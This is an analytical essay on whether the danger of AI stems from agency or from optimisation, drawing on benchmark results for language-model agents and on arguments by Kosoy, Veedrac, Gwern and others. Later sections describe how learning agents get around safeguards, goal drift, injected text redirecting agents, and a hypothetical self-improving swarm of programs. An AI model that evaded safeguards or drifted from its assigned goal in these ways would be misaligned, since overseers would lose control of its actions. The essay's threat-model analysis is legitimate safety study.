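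One commenter suggested that training might favour narrow circuits because gradient descent improves performance on individual examples, whereas evolution selects for what helps across a whole lifetime and so favours general abilities. If this is right, the choice of training tasks should matter. Meta-reinforcement learning scores a network over whole tasks with different answers, which favours a general method of finding the answer over any particular answer.

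Kosoy's formula depends more on the range of environments in which the circuits succeed than on what the circuits are like. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) claims that a language model can do the tasks that closely resemble ones in its training data, and no others. It predicts, for example, that slightly changing the rules of chess should hurt a language model more than a human player. Such a model could still be an agent, but only over a class of environments close to its training data, much as Wang and colleagues' networks did best on the type of machine they had trained on.

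The theory is hard to test without a measure of how similar a test task is to the training tasks. The photographs in the Harlow experiment were all new to the network, but the task was the same as in training, so the result could count for or against the theory. To avoid this ambiguity, researchers would have to specify before a test which tasks count as unfamiliar.

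## How language-model agents cope with unfamiliar tasks

A language model by itself only produces text. Engineers turn it into what they call an agent by using a program called a harness to run it in a loop. The harness sends the model an observation, carries out the action the model chooses, and sends back the result. Actions can include searching the web, running code or moving a robot's arm. Many harnesses also let the model write notes that it can read later, but the model's weights do not change while the loop runs.

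*EvoMemBench* (2026) describes such an agent with two rules, which amount to

action = *π*(history, observation, memory)

new memory = *U*(old memory, observation, action, feedback)

Here *π* is the policy, which may choose partly at random, and *U* is the procedure that updates the notes. Because *π* never changes, anything the agent finds out about its environment can affect its later actions only through the history or the memory. The history may grow too long for the model to process, so the memory has to keep whatever still matters.

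The model learned in the narrow sense before it received the task, while the history and memory let it learn in the wide sense. Written notes aren't parameters in the usual sense, but they are stored data that changes with experience, so one could say that the agent and its files together learn in the narrow sense too.

### Freelance work and a humanoid robot

The Remote Labor Index measures how well such agents do many kinds of paid computer work. It consists of 240 real projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. In one, the client wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a stone of a different cut. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of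 projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in 2026. That is about 38 of the 240 projects. Some of the rise probably came from better harnesses. One addition that improved results was a critic agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision.

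When the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long a professional had taken to complete them, agents' success rate did not fall as the time rose. Agents could not yet transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. The class of environments these agents can steer is therefore wide but irregular, and an average score doesn't show which environments are in it.

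The index also provides little evidence about learning. The client's brief states what the client wants, and an agent that already knows how to model a ring only needs to find out which stone to use. Finding that out is learning in Kosoy's wide sense, but it is little compared with the agent's knowledge of 3D modelling from training.

Agents have more to find out in the humanoid test by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the firm put nine models in control of a simulated robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then started fresh runs with copies of those files in ten new scenes, which had different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in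 43.

Astra's successes were concentrated in four of the ten tasks. It succeeded every time at walking round packages, playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart, and these tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. In the other six tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that, in a separate experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once even though the firm had told them it was fragile.

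Laurente-Ticong notes that a separate controller keeps the robot balanced, so some of the skill in this test comes from outside the model's training and practice. Researchers at Anthropic have found that language models mostly fail when they must control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. The 61 successes therefore depended on the model, its notes and the control software. Running the same model in the same scenes without the files would measure what the practice contributed.

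### Games that withhold the rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to test how efficiently a system acquires a skill it doesn't yet have. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but gets no rules and no stated goal. It has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scoring formula for each level, as it stood at the launch in March 2026:

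score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

The score can't exceed 1. If the human standard is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, it scores 0.25, so an agent that tries everything until something works gets a very low score. People had solved all 135 environments without instructions, but every leading model scored below 1%.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% on games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In a run at a higher effort setting, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI.

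These scores depended heavily on the harness. With the standard harness, the model keeps any notes it writes but loses the private reasoning behind its earlier moves. An alternative harness preserves the reasoning and summarises long conversations instead of cutting off the oldest part. The table also includes an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

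| Model and reasoning effort | Games | Limited memory | Fuller memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | Unpublished | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | Unpublished | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | Unpublished | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, none | Unpublished | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The weights and the set of games are the same within each row, so knowledge stored in training can't by itself explain the gap. The obvious explanation is that the agent learns about each game as it plays and does badly when it can't keep what it has learned. OpenAI observed that without its earlier reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every move.

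However, OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning left in the conversation, so removing it also puts a model into an unfamiliar format, and some of the loss may come from that rather than from the missing information. Astra's gain of more than 60 points in the bottom row is also puzzling. If Astra does no private reasoning at that setting, there is none to preserve, so the gain must come mainly from how the harness handles the rest of the conversation.

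Astra kept notes on the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the steps it still had to carry out, using a compact notation that it made up for each game. When it could also run code, it wrote separate programs for a maze with guards to find routes, handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and check its predictions against what it saw.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built this way of working into a harness. It makes a model write the game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. With two Claude models, the harness scored about 99% on the public games, although it reran low-scoring games with the stronger model and kept the better score. An agent like this has much of what Dovetail's definition requires, a world model and a planner. Both are in files that people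 can read, so researchers don't have to search for them in the network's activity, as they did with Sokoban.

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring Kosoy's distinction directly. It consists of 70 short text games whose rules and goals the player must discover. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, standing on a certain symbol triples the length of a bridge. Many of the games have a sandbox where the player can experiment without using up moves.

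Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games. Battleday and colleagues then gave it a short description of each game's rules and winning conditions, with no advice on strategy. It won 69 and almost stopped using the sandbox. So there were 51 games that Gemini could win when told how they worked, but not when it had to find out for itself. In Kosoy's terms, it was an optimiser in nearly all the games and an agent in about a quarter of them.

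Newer models do better. Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games without being told the rules, and the models that played all 70 won about 57 between them. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt, but many of the players came from puzzle-solving communities, so the result doesn't show how an average person would do.

Battleday and colleagues also converted five public ARC-AGI-3 games into text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, cleared every level of all five in about as many steps as people take. Battleday and colleagues attribute much of the benchmark's difficulty to its visual format. But their harness also let models carry their reasoning from turn to turn, and the table above shows how much that can matter. Running the text versions again but discarding the reasoning after each turn would show which explanation is right.

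### Learning from one task to the next

These games test learning within a single environment, over a few hours at most. An agent working for months would also need to carry lessons from one task to another. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that current agents can't reliably do this, and that storing and retrieving raw text doesn't guarantee better behaviour.

In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave an agent twelve rounds of code repairs in which the same families of problem recurred. The agent proposed instructions for its own future use, and the harness kept those that passed tests. When the agent consulted every stored instruction on every task, lessons from one family interfered with work on another. Storing the instructions by family raised average performance by 0.063 over consulting them all, and by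 0.055 over an agent that never updated its memory.

These two differences imply that the agent with one shared memory did about 0.008 worse than the agent that remembered nothing. In this experiment, learning helped only when the agent had a record of where each lesson applied. Cheng and colleagues used Qwen3-Coder-Next, which is well behind the strongest models, so the interference may affect better models less.

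Comparing early tasks with later ones can also mislead, because the later tasks may be easier. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) addresses this by running each system five times, with the tasks potentially in a different order. It compares agents that keep the whole conversation, agents that maintain a notepad, and agents with software that selects memories for them. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies a similar approach to machine-learning research, and measures how earlier experience changes an agent's starting point, experiments and final result.

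### Separating discovery from recall

A newly invented game may still resemble what a model was trained on. Battleday and colleagues suspect that this resemblance explains part of the recent progress. Developers now train models on a vast range of interactive environments, so many short games may fall somewhere between ones the model has already practised.

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 when the previous record was 7.8%, but Anthropic developed it after the benchmark's format had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where it improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

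An agent that knows the rules before its first move must have recognised the type of puzzle, because it can't have discovered the rules by experiment. It still satisfies Kosoy's formula over a class of familiar-looking puzzles, but that gives no reason to expect success outside that class. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 got better at robot tasks on which it had never explicitly trained. Those tasks may closely resemble others in its training, so the report leaves open whether the model would also succeed at unfamiliar ones.

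Harnesses can also bring in prior knowledge. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness hand-built for one ARC-AGI-3 environment, scored 97.1% in that environment and 0% in one the builders hadn't prepared for.

Researchers could separate discovery from recall by building pairs of games that look identical but have opposite rules. For example, a key might open doors in one version and jam them in the other. An agent that relies on what keys usually do will win the ordinary version at once but keep failing the reversed one, whereas an agent that finds out what the key does should succeed in both after a few tries. Battleday and colleagues mention a related test, NewtonBench, which alters familiar laws of physics so that a model can't just recall them.

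The researchers would also need to vary the agent's memory. They could replace its notes with equally long notes from an unrelated game, since deleting them would also change the format of its input. If performance on the reversed version then drops to the level of a first attempt, the agent was using what it had learned from that version. Giving another copy of the agent the true rules would show whether any remaining failures came from not knowing the rules or from being unable to apply them.

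Training could still have contributed to an agent's success in both versions. In meta-reinforcement learning, training can produce a general method of finding things out, and language models may have acquired one in much the same way. The comparison would show whether the agent had learned the answer in training or only a way to find it.

### Keeping the same goal

An agent in Kosoy's sense steers many worlds towards its goal, which assumes that it has the same goal in all of them. AlphaGo, for example, tries to win from any position. A base model, a network trained to continue text but not trained further as an assistant, continues whatever kind of text it is given, whether a recipe or a quarrel. Some people conclude that base models are less like optimisers than AlphaGo is, because a new prompt leads them to a completely different outcome, whereas an optimiser would return to its target.

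This seems right about base models, but it applies less to agents built from language models. If a harness always keeps one instruction in the model's context, we can count the instruction as part of the system and ask whether the system follows it when everything else changes. Replacing the instruction is then like altering a few bits in the memory of Flint's robot. The system can be retargeted in this way and still be very persistent about whatever target it currently has.

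A language model receives both its instructions and its observations as text, so a sentence on a web page can act as a new instruction. AlphaGo does not have this weakness, because no position on a Go board can change its goal from winning to losing.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues measured how well agents hold a goal. They gave each agent a goal and then exposed it to pressure from competing objectives. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with the models' growing tendency to continue patterns in their history as that history lengthened.

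A 2026 follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that newer models mostly resisted such pressure when they started afresh, but many drifted when they had to continue from the record of a weaker agent that had already strayed from the goal. Agents with written memory could face a similar problem, because their notes on how the environment works can also carry a mistaken idea of the goal into later tasks.

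## Whether the danger of AI depends on agency or on optimisation

The strongest language-model agents can now work out the rules of unfamiliar games, so they are agents in Kosoy's sense over a fairly wide class of worlds. Kosoy thinks that learning, on top of optimisation, is what sets the risk from AI apart from other large risks. The review of Flint's essay makes the case in only a few sentences, but we can set it out as four premises and a conclusion:

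1. To find solutions to AI risk, we need a category that groups together dangers with similar solutions.
2. If optimisation defined the category, it would also include pandemics, the collapse of the vacuum and runaway warming.
3. Those dangers need very different solutions from AI.
4. Unlike them, dangerous AI learns.

Therefore, learning has to be part of what defines AI risk.

Bacteria optimise for infection, and runaway warming optimises for a higher temperature, in Kosoy's broad sense of the word. Vacuum collapse is a speculative danger from physics. Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state, and if a particle accelerator created a large enough bubble of a lower-energy state, the bubble would keep growing and destroy everything it reached. All three processes fit Flint's definition fairly well, because each tends towards the same result from many starting points.

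The third premise is hard to deny, but the fourth needs more support than Kosoy gives it. Besides learning, AI differs from a vacuum bubble in what Flint calls retargetability. Changing a few bits can give a robot a new goal, but no small change would make a vacuum bubble do something useful. This difference matters for solutions because much of alignment consists of giving a system a better target. However, neither retargetability nor learning separates dangerous AI from harmless AI. The square-root program is easy to retarget to the root of three, and the maze explorer learns, yet both are harmless.

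Agency alone is also too broad a criterion. Dictators and companies can steer events in a wide range of circumstances, so they are agents too. Kosoy could restrict the category to artificial agents, but someone who preferred optimisation could equally restrict theirs to artificial optimisers, which would exclude bacteria and the climate. A fairer reading is that Kosoy wants the boundary to explain why AI needs solutions of its own. On that reading, grouping dictators with AI is not a problem, because some of the remedies are similar, such as monitoring and limits on power.

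### Pathogens that adapt

Pandemics are an awkward example for the fourth premise because pathogens evolve. Kosoy had earlier classed evolution as a weak agent, and bacteria that become resistant to one antibiotic after another are adapting to an environment that was not specified in advance.

Medicine shows how weak this agent is. Suppose that one bacterium in a hundred million resists a drug. An infection of a billion bacteria will contain about ten resistant bacteria, which survive the treatment and multiply. If the doctor tries a second drug, the same thing can happen again. But if the doctor gives both drugs at once, and resistance to one doesn't help against the other, only one bacterium in 10¹⁶ will resist both, so the chance that the infection contains even one is about one in ten million.

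Combining the drugs works because evolution has no foresight. Bacteria can't evolve in preparation for a treatment they haven't met, and evolution mostly makes small changes to what already exists. A learner that could read about both drugs beforehand could prepare for the pair. Evolution also produces a narrow range of responses. Bacteria may change their surface proteins in response to a vaccine, but they will never use social tactics such as discrediting doctors.

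Pathogens and advanced AI therefore differ only in degree, in how fast they adapt, how far ahead they can prepare and how many kinds of obstacle they can handle. That is enough for Kosoy's practical purpose, because a large difference of degree can call for different solutions. But it also means that AI risk has no sharp boundary, and that asking whether something learns at all won't tell us whether it poses that kind of risk.

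The boundary may not need a definition of agency. Doctors treat viral infections without agreeing on whether viruses are alive, because they can ask what a treatment will do. People who work on AI could similarly ask whether a system will adapt to a particular countermeasure, and how quickly.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy gives a more modest reason for studying agents. Kosoy accepts that other kinds of AI exist, but wants to address the risk from systems that build sophisticated models of the world and use them to plan for goals people don't share. The solution Kosoy envisages also uses such a system, with a goal people do share, to protect humanity from the others. This sets the scope of the research without implying that every serious danger from AI involves an agent. Kosoy also refers to models and plans, which go beyond "optimisation plus learning" and come close to Dovetail's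 definition by parts.

### Safeguards against something that learns

The distinction matters most when people try to stop a system from doing something. An engineer might lock nine of a maze's ten exits to keep a robot inside. The robot with a table heads for the exit in its table. If that exit is locked, the robot pushes against the door until its battery runs out, and the lock will work just as well tomorrow. The explorer treats a locked door as another wall and keeps looking until it finds the tenth exit.

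The definition of regret makes this precise. Suppose a policy's regret is at most *r* in every world of some class, and the class includes worlds with the safeguard. Then

what the policy earns with the safeguard ≥ the most any policy could earn with the safeguard − *r*

If *r* is small, the safeguard restrains the agent barely more than it would restrain a policy written specifically to defeat it. When nine of the ten doors are locked, a robot that knew about the locks would still get out, so the explorer gets out too, only later, but neither gets out when all ten are locked.

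Safeguards against fixed processes can also fail. The sea may rise above a wall built for lower tides, for example. But the sea doesn't react to the wall, so engineers can study past storms and add a margin. An agent may react to a safeguard, so tests of its behaviour before the safeguard was installed are a much poorer guide to how it will behave afterwards.

A safeguard reliably contains an agent only if it limits every policy the agent could adopt. Cryptographers aim for this kind of guarantee when they prove that, under certain assumptions, no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can break a code. Kosoy hopes for comparable proofs about AI designs, but acknowledges that people would still have to check whether the assumptions hold in practice. For example, a protocol's security proof may assume that passwords are hard to guess, which is false for someone who uses their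 birthday.

A safeguard can also prevent an agent from learning. If touching a locked door shuts the robot down for good, the robot can no longer safely find the open one by trying them. This works only if the robot has no other source of information. Other copies of it may have tried the doors, or its training data may describe the locks.

The robot doesn't have to learn anything itself, either. Somebody who knew about the nine locks could write a table that leads straight to the tenth exit, and a robot that followed it would get past the safeguard without being an agent in Kosoy's sense. A safeguard may fail whenever the robot's policy incorporates knowledge of it, whether the robot learned it or someone else supplied it. Agents are a special concern because they can acquire this knowledge after people have stopped checking.

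### A text predictor that writes an agent

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), a LessWrong essay by Veedrac, is the best-known argument that the danger of AI comes from optimisation rather than agency. It tells the story of a researcher who has built a very capable text predictor and has good reasons to think it harmless. The model has no wants and no memory. Each step of its computation is equivalent to about ten seconds of human thought. Its training never rewarded it for gathering resources or planning across several outputs.

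The researcher asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the researcher asks for a better way, the model writes a script of a few lines. The script would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run whatever code the model returned.

In the main version of the story, the researcher doesn't run the script, but Veedrac then imagines what might happen if it were run. The script might crash or place many orders. But in one call, the model might detect that the programs are badly coordinated and write a new program to manage them. Further calls might improve that program, record results in a database and shut down rival branches. The result would be a self-improving swarm of programs devoted to paperclips, although the model is no cleverer than before and never wanted anything.

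Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being extremely good at finding answers, because some very good answers, including agents, are dangerous. Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't help, because it can recommend calling a different model. If the researcher asks only for advice on running a factory, the advice may lead to self-replicating machines that anyone could misuse. Veedrac compares this to the discovery of DNA, which made engineered viruses possible even though nobody discovered it as part of a plan to end the human race.

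In the comments below *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac adds that agency is mainly a way of using power, not a source of it. A dog is an agent but isn't much of a threat, while a nuclear weapon is close to the best possible answer to a certain problem without being an agent.

The example of the nuclear weapon raises Kosoy's original complaint again. If optimality is the danger, the category includes bombs. The way to reduce the risk from bombs is to control who has them, but that would do nothing about the swarm, which nobody chose to launch as a weapon.

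One commenter objected that separating thinking from acting is misleading, because anyone who carries out a plan has to keep thinking as things change. Veedrac answered that the model in the story does produce its actions one at a time, as needed. Being able to think of a good next action, given what has happened so far, is still different from taking it.

In Kosoy's terms, being able to think of good next actions amounts to having a good policy, and whether a policy counts as an agent depends on how many worlds it would succeed in. By that standard, most of the agency in the story was in the model before the script existed, and the script only connected the model to the world. Veedrac calls the script the agent because it is the part that acts. The two disagree more about which part of the system to call the agent than about what is dangerous.

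Another commenter thought the danger lies in the process of optimising, and that most extremely optimised results are harmless. Measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom might take dangerous capabilities, but the result would only be a number on a piece of paper. Veedrac replied that the number is safe because the range of possible answers is so narrow, as it is for a program that finds the root of an equation, and that the danger appears when the range is wide. For instance, a baseball optimised for speed without limit would release enough energy to end the world.

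The exchange also included an explanation of why strongly optimised results tend to be dangerous. Human life depends on keeping thousands of quantities, such as the oxygen in the air, within narrow ranges, and pushing any one of them to an extreme will usually disturb others. This is plausible for an optimiser that can alter anything, but the explanation assumes that the system has such a wide reach, which is the claim that most needs support.

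A third objection was to Veedrac's claim that training gives the model "a small sliver of general optimality". The commenter called general optimality a fake concept, because no method can do well on every conceivable problem, just as no program can compress every possible book. The reply was that some methods can still do better than others across the problems that actually arise. Kosoy's formula needs the same restriction, since no policy succeeds in every conceivable world.

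The model in the story is dangerous because it gives excellent answers to questions unlike any in its training. If it were optimal only for the texts it trained on, it couldn't usefully answer the question about paperclips by tomorrow. So "optimality" in the essay already includes most of the breadth that Kosoy adds to optimisation and calls learning.

The objection that the essay is more a story than an argument also has some force. The swarm depends on a series of steps, any of which might fail, and Veedrac gives no reason to think they usually succeed. But developers have since made the first step unnecessary. The loop that the model had to invent is now an ordinary product called a harness, and people run the code.

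### Optimising AI that is not an agent

Kosoy challenged Flint to name an AI system that optimises without being an agent. There are several candidates under the restriction that excluded the thermostat, by which a system doesn't count as an agent if it could succeed by responding only to its current input.

A route planner is the simplest example. It searches a map for the fastest way to a destination, and if the driver misses a turn, it calculates a new route. The car, the driver and the planner together tend towards the destination from anywhere on the map. The planner can plan routes in thousands of cities, but somebody always gives it the map, so it never has to work out which city it is in.

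Automated theorem provers also qualify. A traditional prover starts from some axioms and a statement, and applies fixed rules of inference until it reaches a proof. If somebody deletes half of its intermediate results, it can derive them again, given time, because the axioms and the statement contain everything it needs. One could instead draw the boundary around only the part that chooses which step to try next, and treat the rest of the program as that part's environment. A prover that remembers which kinds of step have failed would then be an agent, but only within its proof search.

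A protein designer might start with a random chain of amino acids and keep the changes that raise a score, such as how tightly the protein is predicted to bind to a virus. This is optimisation in a known world if the scoring program is fixed. But if a laboratory makes and measures the best candidates and returns the results, the designer has to find out where its predictions are wrong. The designer and the laboratory together are then an agent over a narrow class of worlds.

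The recommender system is the weakest candidate because it usually has to learn what each viewer likes. Each recommendation is both an attempt to please the viewer and a test of their tastes, as in the slot machine problem. A program that sorted videos by total views would not need to learn this, but it would hardly count as AI.

So Kosoy's challenge has an answer, and Flint's middle tier of AI systems isn't empty. Kosoy could reply that route planners and theorem provers are irrelevant, because the review was about systems powerful enough to change the course of history. That reply is harder to make about the protein designer. A program that finds a molecule to block a virus could perhaps also find one that helps a virus spread, and that could change history without the program having to discover what kind of world it is in.

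But a protein design harms nobody until a person makes the protein, so the danger still involves an agent. The remedies are the same as for other dangerous technologies, such as restricting access and checking what customers order from laboratories. This supports Kosoy's view that dangers from AI agents and dangers from AI tools need different solutions, but it is no reason to call only the dangers from agents AI risk.

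### Services, tools and the pressure to automate

In a 2019 report, Drexler argued that systems like these could together reach superhuman ability in every field, as a collection of services that includes developing new services. Each would do a task with limited scope and duration. A translation service, for example, might need vast knowledge of the world, but its job would end once it had translated the text. Drexler also used a premise that people usually cite in support of AI risk, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If that is true, great intelligence can go with small, bounded goals, for which seizing resources would be a waste of time.

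Holden Karnofsky proposed something similar in 2011 under the name "tool AI". A tool and an agent may both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but the tool displays the result, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, where tricking someone into taking a particular road would serve no purpose. In most software, the calculation is a separate step, so programmers can choose what the program does with the result.

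Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools won't stay tools. The first reason is economic. Suppose a person who approves each decision takes up a share *h* of the total time, and the software becomes *s* times as fast. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

If a person accounts for half the time a process takes, making the software 100 times as fast makes the whole process only about twice as fast. Removing the person as well makes it 200 times as fast. In high-frequency trading, a firm that kept a person in the process would be too slow to compete.

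People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", each team combines people and programs. At first the people chose most of the moves, and later they picked among the programs' suggestions. From about 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Gwern's second reason is that agents will be more intelligent. A program that can choose which examples to study, which experiment to run and how long to think will learn more from the same resources. A short proof also shows that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose to only display its answer, so it can match any tool, and it will do better wherever acting helps.

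The proof is about what an agent could achieve with the best policy. An agent that doesn't yet know which actions are harmful may do worse than a tool, because its additional actions can be traps. Gwern partly allows for this by assuming that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The examples of internal choices are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a network that selects which part of an image to process has more options than one that doesn't, but gains no ability to send an email or hire a contractor.

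The economic argument has held up better. Companies now sell language models as agents that complete whole projects, and customers plainly want them. Even a tool that only gives advice can affect the world a great deal if people follow it. Gwern mentions Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower. Suppose 4,000 drivers can choose between two routes. Each route has a wide stretch that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes *n*/100 minutes when *n* cars use it. The drivers split evenly, and the trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then a route planner finds a shortcut that lets drivers use both narrow stretches and avoid both wide ones. Everyone takes it, and the trip now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can do better by going back, since a wide stretch would take 45 minutes instead of 40.

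Here the planner gives every driver the best available route and makes all of them worse off. It has no goal of its own and learns nothing, so the harm comes from optimisation without agency. As one would expect from Kosoy's distinction, the city can close the shortcut and the planner won't try to reopen it.

Drexler's services have a different problem, which is that somebody has to combine them. A service that makes plans, one that writes code and one that keeps records can together do what Veedrac's swarm did, and inspecting each one separately would not reveal this. Drexler shows that people could get the benefits of advanced AI without building a general agent, but the decision rests with companies that gain by automating the last human step.

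Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini disagree that this trend makes things worse. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, they argue that agents built from language models are safer because they pursue goals that people have written in ordinary language and can read. If so, the danger depends more on what kind of agent a system is than on whether it is an agent. But their argument holds only if the written goal drives the agent's behaviour, and experiments on goal drift show that it sometimes doesn't.

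### Confining a powerful optimiser

If agents are hard to avoid, people might still limit what an optimiser can affect. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair lists as an open problem whether a powerful optimising system could have an inherently limited domain. Altair compares optimisation to the potential energy behind a dam, which is enormous but which engineers know how to contain. No comparable theory exists for containing optimisation.

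The examples so far suggest that a system's domain can be limited by its knowledge or by its task. A chess program acts only within the game because it has no information about anything else. A translation system may have broad knowledge, but more power would not help it complete a bounded task. Developers have commercial reasons to give systems broader knowledge or longer tasks, which can remove these limits.

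Limiting the output seems more robust, but the output can still affect the world when people use it. This is less of a concern with a theorem prover, because a simple program can check its proofs line by line. Nobody has to trust the prover, and a false proof does no harm beyond the time spent checking it. Few tasks allow such a complete check. A business plan or a protein may pass every test its designers thought of and still have an effect they didn't foresee.

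A correct proof can have effects outside mathematics if it shows how to break a code. Whether a system's effects stay within a domain therefore depends partly on what its users do with its output, and restricting the system alone can't settle that. A theory like the one Altair wants would also have to cover the users, who are agents by any definition.

### Doing without the word

The whole dispute may arise because "agency" is a bad concept. In a 2019 essay, Kovařík asks which problems would remain if we banned the word. One is how to detect optimisation from a system's structure or origin, before seeing what it does. Another is whether we owe a system moral consideration because it seems to have goals. Kovařík also asks when we should treat something as part of the environment and when as another player that may be modelling us.

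Another problem on the list concerns AlphaZero, a program that plays board games at a superhuman level. AlphaZero would do nothing with access to the internet, whereas a person would find out what it was for and start using it. Kovařík asks how to tell in advance which of these a given system would do.

These last two problems are close to Kosoy's concerns. Kosoy's formula is about whether a system can cope with an unfamiliar environment, and how a system will respond to a safeguard depends largely on whether it can model us. Both questions remain if we ban the word, and arguably become clearer.

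*Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* recommends a milder ban. In standard reinforcement learning (RL) terminology, every trained policy is an agent, which suggests goals and schemes where there may be none. The author now says "policy" unless there is a specific reason to think it is agentic, and doesn't regard RL as much more dangerous than other ways of adjusting a network's weights. This fits Kosoy's distinction well, since a table of moves is a policy, and one has to show that it can handle other mazes before calling it anything more.

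*Tabooing ‘Agent’ for Prosaic Alignment* tries to restate the alignment problem without using the concepts of agents, goals or optimisation. Developers search through a huge number of possible models for one that passes their tests, but the tests cover only a small fraction of the situations in which the model will be used. A model that fails in a new situation may do something random and useless, which is a benign failure, or something competent that nobody wanted, which is a malign failure and may be catastrophic. The alignment problem is to prevent malign failures while reducing benign ones.

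The essay illustrates this with a robot for clearing rubbish dumps. It passes every test in simulation, but in a real dump it clears the rubbish by building tiny self-replicating machines, which then consume the earth. The robot can only build these machines, so it isn't generally intelligent.

The robot is a hard case for Kosoy's boundary. It follows a fixed recipe, so it isn't an agent, and its machines spread much as a pathogen does. Once they were loose, stopping them would be like stopping a pandemic. But preventing the disaster would have required better testing of a trained model before release, which is a central part of AI safety. So whether two dangers "need different solutions" depends on whether we mean prevention or response. Kosoy's boundary works better for response, where it matters most whether the threat will adapt.

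After excluding agency from the argument, the author reintroduces it as a hypothesis. If the search favours simple models and the tests cover a very wide range of situations, most models that pass may contain a general procedure for maximising some goal, because such a procedure is a short way to handle many different situations correctly. The author isn't sure this is true, but would find it reassuring, since people could then predict a model's behaviour in new situations from its goal. A commenter found that reaction surprising, because a model with a goal may also have a reason to deceive. Another pointed out that someone would still have to read the goal from the network.

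In the same discussion, the reader asked what a non-agentic approach might look like. The author suggested penalising agent-like designs during the search, but noted that this might produce a system that copes with just as many situations by some stranger method. That system would still be an agent by Kosoy's formula, and the penalty would have removed only the features that made it recognisable as one.

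A LessWrong contributor raised a more philosophical doubt in 2026, arguing that agency isn't a natural kind, a category that reflects how the world is divided, as the chemical elements do, and not just what people find convenient. On this view, people are bundles of impulses and habits, and AI systems are just as messy. "Agency" is a useful summary of such processes, but researchers go wrong when they treat it as a thing with an essence and assume that every agent is on its way to becoming a perfect maximiser of some utility function.

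One reason for this assumption is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves a person with inconsistent preferences worse off. Suppose someone prefers being a good writer to being a bad one, but has no preference between being a lawyer and being either kind of writer. They might give up good writing for the law, and then give up the law for bad writing. The contributor answers that they can avoid this by refusing any trade that isn't a definite improvement. They would keep their first career and never have to decide how writing compares with law.

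Kosoy treats such arguments as evidence rather than proof, and gives a stronger reason for using utility functions in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, which is that so much successful theory, including control theory and game theory, depends on them. The doubt about maximisers hardly affects the formula that an agent is an optimiser that learns, because a system can succeed in many worlds while having incomplete preferences, as people do. We can also test the formula without believing in an essence of agency.

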